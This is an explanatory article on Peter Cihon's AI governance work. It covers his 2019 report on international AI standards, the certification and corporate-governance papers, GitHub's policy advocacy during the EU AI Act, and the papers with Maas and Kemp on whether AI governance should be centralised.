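# Peter Cihon: AI Governance Research and Policy Work at GitHub

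## Who Peter Cihon is and the background to his work

Peter Cihon is a technology policy researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the laws, institutions and professional rules that shape how people build and use AI. He first wrote about international institutions for AI as an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He then joined the policy team of GitHub, a website where software developers store and share code, and argued for the interests of open-source developers while the European Union was writing its AI Act. By January 2026 he was a senior advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI systems and develops guidelines for them.

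### Career

Before working on AI, Cihon worked on internet access. ICANNWiki, a wiki about the bodies that coordinate internet names and addresses, lists a fellowship at LIRNEasia, a policy research group in Sri Lanka. He studied zero-rated promotions in Myanmar there, in which mobile operators don't charge for the data used by certain services. He earned his undergraduate degree at Williams College in Massachusetts and a master's in technology policy at Cambridge. In 2018 he and four co-authors wrote a Cambridge master's thesis, *Why Certify?*, on how to get more firms to adopt a cybersecurity certification framework proposed by the EU. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Cihon cited the thesis for two reasons a firm might follow a voluntary standard: protection in lawsuits and cheaper insurance.

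He wrote the 2019 report as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, especially existential risks, which could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. It was one of the first academic institutes to research the risks of advanced AI. The Center left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which the institute belonged to, froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

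Cihon still held the affiliation in July 2019, when he restated his case for standards in *AI & Global Governance*, a short article for the United Nations University. His biography there lists his subject as "global private regulation", meaning rules for worldwide use made by firms and expert bodies instead of governments.

Cihon's biographies don't give the months he joined or left GitHub, but he was probably on the staff by the end of 2020. His earliest post on the company's blog, *Updates to our Terms of Service and Privacy Statement now merged*, concerns changes that GitHub had announced in October, and GitHub lists it among posts from late 2020 on the page of another announcement, *Update on an employee matter*. He later led GitHub's policy on AI and cybersecurity, according to *Peter Cihon*, an undated biography from TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress.

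He kept publishing research during those years. *AI Certification* (2021), written with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum, returned to the subject of the Cambridge thesis, which Kleinaltenkamp had also co-written. In September 2021 Baum announced another paper with Cihon and Schuett, on how to govern AI companies in the public interest. TechCongress also records that Cihon advised the AI observatory of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. AI:FAR, an AI research programme at Cambridge, later published a profile, *Peter Cihon*, that describes a project on how existing law might keep humans in control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

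Because Cihon both publishes research and works on policy for GitHub, it matters whose views each document represents. The certification paper states that it does not reflect the views of its authors' employers. A GitHub filing represents the company's position and can be attributed to Cihon personally only if he signed it.

Cihon still listed GitHub as his affiliation in February 2025, on *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), which he wrote with Stein and colleagues. On 8 January 2026, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) named him as its contact and gave his title as senior advisor. He most likely changed jobs between those dates. According to TechCongress, he leads CAISI's industry partnerships and standards work. The January notice is the latest dated document that places him there, and it is uncertain whether he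 still holds the post.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's aims, which included spreading AI through the American economy, protecting American AI from adversaries and tracking competition with China. These aims are more national than Cihon's focus in 2019, when he wrote about coordination among all the countries that develop AI.

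### GitHub and its policy team

GitHub takes its name from Git, a free program that records every change to a set of files so that many people can work on the same code without overwriting one another's work. Developers keep their projects on GitHub's servers, propose changes to other people's projects and discuss those changes in public. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source software, along with the private code of paying customers. Microsoft bought the company in 2018 for $7.5 billion.

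Government policy affects a company like GitHub even when it isn't aimed at the company. Sanctions limit which countries' developers GitHub may serve, and a rule that made volunteers liable for code they give away would reduce the supply of shared code the site depends on. On its policy site, *Fighting for developers*, GitHub counts norms and standard practices as policy alongside laws and regulations. A review of the team's work in 2020, also titled *Fighting for developers* (2021), covers an export licence that let GitHub fully serve developers in Iran again, a letter on net neutrality in Mexico and support for immigrants in US courts, and mentions contributions to the OECD's research on AI policy.

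Cihon's first post describes how GitHub keeps its own terms of service in a public repository, where users can comment on a draft or propose edits, and lets anyone copy and adapt the text. He presented this partly as a way to familiarise policymakers with how open source works. The later posts that GitHub lists under his name cover topics including digital sovereignty and a UN forum on internet governance, and from about 2023 they turn to AI.

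GitHub has a commercial stake in these arguments. It sells Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and its owner is a major investor in OpenAI. Its interests often coincide with those of unpaid developers, but may not always.

### Standards, certification and international regimes

A standard is an agreed rule for how a product is made or how an organisation works. The fixed dimensions of a shipping container are a product standard, which lets any crane or lorry built to the same measurements handle the box. A process standard applies to an organisation's conduct, such as the steps a company takes to protect its customers' data. International standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE bring experts together to agree on standards for worldwide use.

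Following a standard is normally voluntary, but Cihon described several ways it can become hard to avoid. A national regulator may write the standard into law. A World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member states that regulate a product to draw on the relevant international standard where a suitable one exists, though it does not oblige them to regulate. Buyers can also require compliance. A project manager at the US Department of Defense may cite a standard in the request for bids, put it in the contract and then judge the contractor's work against it. Large multinational companies can make similar demands of their suppliers.

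The AI Act adopts another such arrangement from European product law. The law states a requirement in broad terms, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted the result as a "harmonised standard", a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirement. The company may prove compliance in some other way, but following the standard is usually easier. In December 2021 the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance wrote in *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* that this feature of the draft Act had so far provoked little academic debate.

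Certification is one way to check whether a company does what it claims. A certifier, usually a third party, states that a product or organisation meets a standard. Schuett's summary of the 2021 certification paper, in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, gives university degrees, energy labels on household appliances and certificates for quality management as examples. Each addresses an information asymmetry, where one party knows something that the other cannot easily find out. An employer cannot re-examine a graduate in every subject, and a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool cannot readily inspect how the vendor trained it. Both can rely on a certificate only as far as they can trust the certifier.

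Standards are one part of how states and firms coordinate across borders. Political scientists call the larger whole a "regime", meaning the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which countries' expectations converge on a given issue. A regime is more than a treaty and need not have a headquarters. The regime that protects the ozone layer started with the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework agreement with few firm obligations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added binding cuts in the production of harmful chemicals, and the parties have since tightened those cuts at regular meetings. Several regimes often touch the same issue. For example, trade law, human rights law and telecommunications rules all affect data that crosses borders. Scholars call a network of three or more overlapping regimes on a common issue a "regime complex".

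### The parts of an AI system, and which of them can be open

Developers train a modern AI model on data, such as a large collection of text or images. Training code repeatedly feeds the data through a neural network, compares the output with the desired output, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to reduce the error. A large model has billions of weights. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, but running the model requires other code to load them and apply them to an input.

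Users rarely interact with a model in that bare state. Deployment software adds an interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and connections to other programs. For AI agents, this software determines much of what the model can do. CAISI describes an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to act with. One piece of scaffolding may limit a model to chat, while another may let the same model run any code it writes.

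Different people can make and release each of these parts, which is why "open" has caused so much confusion in AI. The term has a settled meaning in ordinary software, where an open-source licence lets anyone inspect, modify and share the code and use it for any purpose. Open-source AI extends those freedoms to the weights, code and other components of an AI system. "Open weights" is a narrower term, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters, with or without the code and data behind them. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model or train it further for a new task, but without the data and training code, outsiders cannot reproduce it or fully see how it was made.

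Meta released the weights of its Llama models for download, but its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so the models were not open source in the strict sense. Training data remains the most disputed component because developers often lack the right to republish what they collected. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, decided in 2024 to ask for detailed information about the data, but not necessarily the data itself.

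AI models with published weights are difficult to regulate because their developers have little control over them. A company that offers its model only through its own website can monitor how people use it and cut someone off, while a developer who publishes the weights can do neither and cannot recall the copies. But publishing the weights also lets outsiders study and repair the model without asking permission. Legislators who place duties on "the provider" of an AI system have to decide whether that word covers someone who only put one component online.

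### How the EU made the AI Act

The European Union faced that decision in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, required transparency in some other cases and left the rest largely unregulated.

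The scheme works best when a system has one evident purpose. It is poorly suited to general-purpose AI models, the Act's eventual term for models that can serve many tasks, because the same language model may write poems and rank job applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and less than a week later the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its position on the draft. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, adding specific duties for the makers of what it called "foundation models".

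An EU law of this type needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council, so their negotiators then met, with the Commission taking part, to merge the two versions into a single text. This was the last chance for outside groups to influence the wording, and in July 2023 GitHub and five other organisations published a joint paper addressed to the negotiators. The negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties take effect in stages, with the bans applying from February 2025 and the rules for new general-purpose models from August 2025.

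Three cases follow. The first is Cihon's 2019 report, written two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, in which he asked whether existing standards bodies could spread safe practices among AI developers in rival countries. The second is his papers with Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, in which they compare a single central institution for AI with many separate ones. The third is his work at GitHub, where he advocated for open-source developers during the final negotiation of the AI Act and later worked on the autonomy of AI agents.

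## The 2019 report on international standards for AI

Cihon wrote *Standards for AI Governance* for AI researchers and their employers, few of whom had dealt with a standards committee. He argued that existing committees could write safety rules for AI, and that existing laws and business pressures could spread those rules among competing countries. He did not expect this to happen by itself, least of all for rules about research.

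### From national competition to a shared rule

Governments were publishing AI strategies at the time to attract researchers and companies. Cihon feared that they would also compete by regulating lightly, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. This can happen even if no company moves abroad or threatens to, because officials know that companies could. In a footnote he conceded that such races are uncommon in practice, since policies and corporate investments change slowly. He expected the high stakes in AI to overcome this inertia, but gave no evidence.

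A rule that applied everywhere would make lax regulation less attractive. Cihon wanted existing bodies to write it, citing research that private groups achieve more when they work with states and through established organisations. He thought a specialised treaty organisation, like the one for nuclear safety, might also suit AI, but he did not discuss its design. If states created one, it could take over the standards already written. Cihon later examined the question of a central institution with Maas and Kemp.

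Cihon saw two advantages in the way standards bodies work. Anyone who wants to change a draft has to give technical reasons, so experts have more influence than they would as witnesses before a legislature. The committees also have long experience in reaching consensus, which does not require unanimity and often takes only small changes to the text. He acknowledged that politics still plays a role, because several versions of a standard can be technically sound but favour different firms.

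Trade law, national regulation, government purchasing and the demands of large companies would then spread the resulting standards. These pressures can reinforce one another. A multinational company that must meet a standard in one large market may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that local competitors bear the same cost. DuPont did this when it pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

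Cihon also hoped standards would help rival labs trust each other. A lab that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about how it works without publishing its research. But common standards also make an industry more efficient, which could speed up the competition he was worried about. He thought safety standards and greater trust could offset this effect.

### Network and enforced standards

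How easily a standard spreads depends on why people would follow it. Cihon uses the term "network standard" for one that becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. For example, a phone that can call any other phone is more useful than one that can call only the same model. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which everyone gains from making the same choice, even if they disagree about which choice is best. Once they have settled on a standard, nobody gains by leaving it, so nobody has to enforce it.

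An "enforced standard" burdens its adopter and benefits others. A factory that cuts its pollution, for example, pays for the equipment while its neighbours get cleaner air. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all cooperated. So someone outside the firm has to reward compliance or punish noncompliance, and someone has to check whether the firm complies. Cihon combined this distinction with the one between product and process standards to get four types of standard.

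| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11); dimensions of shipping containers (ISO 668) | Quality management (ISO 9001); information security management (ISO/IEC 27001) |
| **Enforced** | Paper from sustainable sources (Forest Stewardship Council); CE marking for products sold in Europe | Environmental management (ISO 14001); functional safety of road vehicles (ISO 26262) |

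Both kinds of process standard had spread widely by 2017. Organisations held nearly 40,000 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications in 159 countries and over 360,000 ISO 14001 certifications in 171 countries. ISO 14001 certification can cost $100,000 or more per facility, which firms paid partly to improve their reputation with environmental regulators. Cihon took this as evidence that a voluntary standard can lead firms around the world to bear real costs for the benefit of others, but he noted that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems.

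The number of certificates does not measure how much firms changed. *AI Certification* cites studies that found that firms with an ISO 14001 certificate were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that those practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations, and cleaner firms may simply be more willing to apply for certification.

### A safety checklist for AI research

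The typology predicts trouble for one of Cihon's own proposals, a standard that would require researchers to complete a checklist before starting a project. They would specify what the system is meant to do, what they have done to keep it reliable in unusual conditions, and how they will confirm that it behaves as intended.

The checklist is a process standard because it governs how people work, whatever they produce. It is an enforced standard because following it takes the lab's time and may delay its results, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders who might otherwise be harmed by an accident.

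ISO 14001 has the same structure, but a factory has customers and regulators who can ask to see its certificate. A lab doing basic research often has no buyer who could require the checklist in a contract. Cihon argued that, in general, demand for a standard is harder to create the further its subject is from ordinary market transactions. He found no precedent for a standard on how to conduct fundamental research and thought such a standard was unlikely to emerge without a concerted effort by the AI community.

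Trade law does not help here either, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers products and their related processes but not fundamental research. The agreement is weak even for products. In 2015 member states filed about 25,000 notices of national measures and raised 473 concerns, but they brought only six disputes, and few past disputes had been resolved successfully. Governments may also depart from international standards for urgent reasons of safety or national security, and scholars disagree about whether the agreement covers software with no physical product.

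In June 2019 the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) cited Cihon's report in a submission to NIST, which was drafting a plan for US involvement in AI standards. They warned that market demand understates the need for safety standards in research and proposed the same checklist. They called for a larger government role than Cihon had, saying that the need would otherwise go unmet. For example, they suggested that agencies signal that they might later require certain standards from their suppliers, which would create some of the missing demand.

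### Who was writing AI standards in 2019

Two groups were developing international standards for AI. SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and IEC, was drafting two standards on basic concepts and three technical reports, on trustworthiness, bias and the robustness of neural networks. IEEE was further along, with a broad series that included a standard on designing systems to fail safely. Cihon still expected SC 42 to matter more in the long run, because governments often write ISO standards into law and he found no case of a government doing so with an IEEE standard.

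China and the United States both wanted to lead SC 42, as Cihon recounted in his United Nations University article. They settled on an American secretariat and a chairman who was a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing.

The leading AI labs were mostly absent from the standards committees. Among them, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on its British equivalent. IEEE's working groups had very few volunteers from leading organisations. The labs had the technical knowledge and money to influence a standard, but they lacked current information about the committees' work and experience of how committees operate.

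Cihon made four recommendations in response:

- Labs should build up their own knowledge of standardisation, or find partners who have it.
- Researchers should join the committees. They could also develop a standard elsewhere and hand it over later, as Adobe did with the PDF format.
- Researchers should study which technical standards AI needs and how to get them adopted around the world.
- Developers should use standards to spread a culture of safety. For example, a software package could ask researchers about risks and precautions before letting them train a model.

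The software example avoids part of the enforcement problem because the researcher sees the question whether or not a customer or regulator cares about it, but the software cannot ensure a thoughtful answer.

### Two prototype standards

Cihon hoped that the checklist, the simplest form of a research safety standard, would grow into a family of standards. One would define high-risk projects or sort projects into levels of risk, as engineers already do in functional safety. Another would list the precautions for each level, and others would set out how to monitor and certify labs. In the most developed version, a third party would certify labs and might verify compliance by monitoring in real time how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware. Cihon recognised that such enforcement would be new, and he expected early trials to go better outside SC 42, at research institutes already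 studying monitoring and cooperation.

His other prototype was a common way to measure what an AI system can do. States could use it to decide which systems need stricter precautions, or to write an agreement that applies only to systems above a certain level of capability. ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions similarly support the Paris Agreement.

Researchers already had benchmarks for particular tasks, and some had begun to combine them. Cihon cited GLUE, which combines nine tests of language understanding. He wanted a broader framework for combining such tests, but warned that the underlying science had to come first. Language models overtook GLUE's human baseline in mid-2019, within months of the report, after which it was of little use for assessing the strongest systems. A capability standard would therefore need frequent revision, but an international agreement works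 best with a fixed measure.

### Certification and pressure on companies

Cihon returned to the problem of enforcement in two papers in 2021. *AI Certification* draws on management research to explain how a certificate can fail. It may be inaccurate because the company displaying it doesn't do what it implies. Or the company may meet every criterion, but the criteria do little to achieve the intended goal. For instance, a rule requiring a particular dataset because it represents the population well could hold developers back once a better dataset exists.

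The first failure is a serious risk for a research checklist. Outsiders can sometimes detect bias in a system by collecting many of its outputs, but they cannot tell from those outputs how thoroughly the developer tested it. The paper calls such hidden features "Potemkin attributes" and recommends repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence. Failure should also lead to lost business or a damaged reputation for the company.

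Cihon and his three co-authors reviewed seven certification programmes and proposals and interviewed representatives of three. They found schemes for AI systems, individuals and organisations, but none that certified the management process by which a company develops AI. Several schemes barely existed. Malta's government programme, launched in summer 2020 with a dedicated regulator, had received no applications. Cihon and his co-authors also doubted that certification would work for AI at or above human level in many domains, because people might be powerless to make the corrections identified in an assessment. They saw a role for certifying such systems only during development, while people were still in charge.

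*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), by Cihon, Schuett and Baum, covers nine types of actor who can influence an AI company, including managers, workers, investors, the media and governments. Some of them can put pressure on a company when its customers don't. After someone leaked Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to classify drone video, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it and the company withdrew. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a similar letter against selling facial recognition to the police, and shareholders put forward resolutions, but the company continued until 2020, when it stopped shortly after IBM did, during mass protests against police violence.

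These cases show that pressure can work, but not how often it does. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), Baum's organisation, noted in a summary that the paper did not evaluate how effective the different approaches are. It added that companies in an industry consortium can agree on good practice and then formalise it as a standard.

### What the standards bodies have produced since

SC 42 has completed the work Cihon listed in 2019. Its three technical reports came out in 2020 and 2021, and its standards on terminology and machine learning systems followed in 2022. NIST drew heavily on ISO's risk management standards and the ISO/IEC terminology for its voluntary 2023 AI risk framework, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023).

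The committee's most important standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls and keep improving them. An outside auditor can certify the management system, so the standard fills the gap Cihon and his co-authors found two years earlier.

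Frontier labs have begun to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and Microsoft and Google have certificates for some of their AI products. This is a clear change from 2019, although a company can adopt a standard without helping to write it. The standard is also much less demanding than the research standard Cihon had in mind. It lets organisations decide how much risk to accept and limit a certificate to part of their operations. Business customers ask for such certificates when they buy AI services, so the standard has spread close to the market, as his typology would predict.

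Standards for the most advanced research face an additional obstacle. A standard normally records practices that experts already agree on and spreads them from the leading firms to everyone else, but the leading firms' systems raise problems that nobody has yet solved.

### Late standards and the AI Act

Cihon called standards an "agile tool" in the title of his United Nations University article, meaning agile compared with other forms of international governance. The OECD's privacy principles had taken nearly 40 years to gain real force, whereas a standard normally takes no more than four years to develop and publish, and faster procedures exist. SC 42's early standards roughly fit that estimate.

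The AI Act was a harder test of the claim, because companies were relying on standards to work out how to comply with a law. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

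By then, the EU had postponed the rules themselves. In the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), legislators said that late standards had made compliance harder than expected, as had delays in setting up national authorities and systems for assessing products. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules only after it confirmed that standards were available, subject to a final deadline. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

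The first European standard took about three years and five months, which is within Cihon's estimate of four years. The Commission had allowed less than two years. Much of the delay therefore came from a timetable that standards bodies rarely meet, though the remaining standards may well exceed Cihon's estimate too. Most treaties take longer than four years, but four years is a long time in AI. The Commission made its request two months after GPT-4 was released.

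The delay also exposed a risk that Cihon had not discussed. In his account, laws give force to standards that would otherwise be voluntary. But legislators postponed binding duties in the AI Act partly because the standards were not ready, so companies that wanted the duties to start later had little reason to help the committees finish sooner.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the main problem is the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems rather than timing. In this view, the amendments are largely cosmetic and only give the EU more time. If that is right, publishing standards on time would have made the law easier to follow without reducing its demands.

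By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include the most advanced systems. It directs developers to a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance.

### Who should decide what a standard contains

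Cihon counted the influence of experts among the strengths of standards bodies, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, sees a weakness in it. Industry leads these bodies, which have mostly worked on technical problems. The EU has asked them for standards on matters such as whether a dataset is "representative". That question involves statistics, law and ethics, and engineers have no special authority on ethics.

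Other people can take part in principle, but the institute lists several obstacles. Membership costs money, drafts are usually confidential, and reading a finished standard may cost hundreds of pounds. Most people with the necessary technical knowledge already work in industry. Sending more experts from labs, as Cihon advises, would improve the technical quality of the standards but also increase the industry's share of the seats.

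Cihon and the critics largely agree that international rivalry is a further difficulty. In 2019 he described how the contest over 5G mobile networks had politicised standard-setting, because companies can earn large sums when a standard includes their patents, and he warned that the same could happen with AI. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that the EU was trying to reduce foreign influence in its standards bodies and was willing to depart from international standards to suit European needs. Such departures weaken the case for standards as a single set of rules that rival countries share.

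The institute compares AI with medicine, where standards also involve difficult value judgements but are not the only way to settle them. Regulators assess new drugs before doctors can prescribe them, and a court can hear expert witnesses and find a doctor negligent even if the doctor followed the standard. On this view, AI standards can still be useful even if they are incomplete, provided that regulators and courts can hold a company responsible even when it has complied with them.

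## One central institution or many: the papers with Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp

In his 2019 report, Cihon relied on existing standards bodies and left open whether AI also needed its own international institution. He explored that question with Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In early 2019 they helped write a proposal for new UN bodies on AI. A year later they were more cautious and warned that a badly designed central institution could be worse than a fragmented set of separate ones.

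### The 2019 proposal to the United Nations

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, to suggest how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. In February 2019 seven researchers from Cambridge and Oxford sent the panel *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (Kemp, Cihon et al., 2019), which called for a dedicated and well-funded regime under the UN. The proposal left the regime's legal form open, saying it could be an agency like the World Health Organization (WHO), a related organisation like the World Trade Organization (WTO) or a subsidiary of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme.

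They suggested three components:

- A coordinator would bring together the AI rules emerging in fields such as shipping and road traffic, and promote treaties on neglected issues. The UN Environment Programme had done this for the environment, including the ozone layer.
- An Intergovernmental Panel on AI would measure and forecast the progress of AI and its effects. It would publish an assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues.
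- A UN AI Research Organisation would use government money to build AI for public purposes and to study how to improve AI techniques safely.

Kemp and colleagues also wanted groups other than states to have votes, as employers and workers do at the International Labour Organization (ILO). The final report of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), set out three possible architectures for digital cooperation in general, not just AI.

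Canada and France had meanwhile proposed their own international panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. The three researchers wrote their next paper with this setback in mind.

### Six considerations from the history of other regimes

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp examined the history of trade, environmental and arms control agreements for lessons about governing AI. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because most of its rules fall under the WTO, while environmental policy is much less centralised, with hundreds of separate agreements.

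Some experts objected that AI is too varied to govern as a single subject. The three replied that energy and the environment also have fuzzy boundaries, yet countries have ministries for them. A central body could also govern only part of the field, such as the most dangerous applications or the computing hardware that all large AI systems need.

**Political power** is an argument for centralisation. The WTO is so influential that countries negotiating environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No environmental body has comparable authority. The UN Environment Programme cannot overrule treaty bodies when their work overlaps, and their policies sometimes conflict. For example, the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The parties took almost three decades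 to agree to phase them down. In AI, a strong central body could act on forecasts of new problems across the whole field.

**Efficiency and participation** also favor a central institution. Each environmental agreement has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them all. AI meetings were already multiplying in 2020, and companies could more easily afford to attend than charities and campaign groups. If only companies attend, they are more likely to capture the process. Separate institutions also have to compete for the same few machine learning experts.

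Slowness and brittleness count against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change was also slow, taking three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially difficult because a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more about the technology than governments do.

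A central institution may also be hard to change. The ILO struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and critics accused the WHO of undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A patchwork does not remove this danger, since the richest companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting. The larger worry is that a prominent failure would discredit better proposals for years. Regular renegotiation, expiry dates and a modular structure can reduce the risk of brittleness, so the three did not consider it inherent in centralisation.

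**Breadth and depth** conflict in any treaty, because the more it demands, the fewer states will join. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later withdrew. This conflict is a particular problem for a central body, which needs both wide membership and strict rules to work. For example, the leading countries have resisted limits on military AI. If there were several smaller treaties on autonomous weapons, covering testing, liability and use, those countries might at least accept one or two.

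**Forum shopping** means choosing, leaving or creating an international venue to get a preferred outcome. It could help or harm AI governance. Rich countries moved the question of intellectual property in trade from a UN conference to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, and got the outcome they wanted despite protests from developing countries. When talks on landmines stalled at the UN's conventional weapons forum, campaigners and sympathetic states negotiated a ban, the Ottawa Treaty, elsewhere. In 2020 activists were threatening to do the same for autonomous weapons. The tactic can break a deadlock, but it can also produce a weak agreement without the states that matter most.

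**Policy coordination** could also favor either one central institution or several separate ones. A central institution makes contradictory mandates less likely, but separate institutions can coordinate by themselves, as many did when the parties to the UN climate convention asked them to cut emissions in their own fields. Some scholars prefer such "polycentric" arrangements because they allow experiments at different scales. Trade policy took decades to come together from many agreements into the WTO. There may not be that much time for AI, and controls on computing power or data would affect nearly every use of it at once.

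### A conditional answer

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of AI issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also concluded that, because fragmentation would probably persist for the time being, someone should monitor whether the existing institutions were organising themselves or falling short.

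The monitors would look at three things: how far the institutions' principles and rules contradict one another ("conflict"), what steps they take to work together, such as joint projects ("coordination"), and whether they fill gaps in governance before a problem becomes acute ("catalyst"). The researchers suggested surveying experts, mapping which institutions cite one another, and using software to check their documents for contradictions. The OECD's AI observatory, which Cihon later advised, or a coordinating board of UN agency heads could regularly review the results, which could then inform a democratic decision on whether to centralise further.

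Their companion article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), came out in the journal *Global Policy* in December 2020. It kept both recommendations, drew on security regimes as well as trade and the environment, and applied the trade-offs to "high-level machine intelligence", which the conference paper had defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a difficult case for both approaches, because such machines could change the risks faster than an institution with a narrow mandate could adapt, but forum shopping could cause delay when there was little time to act.

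### The limits of the historical method

The three researchers illustrated each consideration with a few well-known cases rather than a systematic sample of regimes, and the choice of cases matters. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. The 2020 paper cites it under political power as an example of poor coordination. Both descriptions are fair, so the fragmented environmental regime includes a striking success as well as failures. The WTO's record is also hard to attribute to its structure, since it had strong American support from the start. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested that the main obstacle for AI might be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would only add complexity.

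They also did not weight the considerations. Two favour centralisation, two count against it and two depend on the design, but this even split does not make the result a tie. A government that expects a catastrophe within a few years would care most about speed and strict rules. A government with only a handful of diplomats to cover every AI meeting might care most about cost.

The paper deliberately leaves open what a central institution should look like. This was reasonable in early 2020, when few detailed proposals existed, but it makes the main conclusion hard to test. If a central body failed, its supporters could always blame the design. The monitoring plan has a similar weakness because it does not specify how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, would justify a new institution.

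### Later proposals and criticism

Three years later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its twelve authors, had also worked on the 2019 submission. The organization would check whether each country's regulators held AI developers to minimum international standards, much as existing bodies do for aviation, shipping and money laundering. National regulators would deal with the companies directly, which would make it harder for foreign governments to learn the companies' secrets.

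Participating countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. This goes well beyond the trade agreement that Cihon had hoped in 2019 would spread standards, because a country that ignored the rules would lose access to markets.

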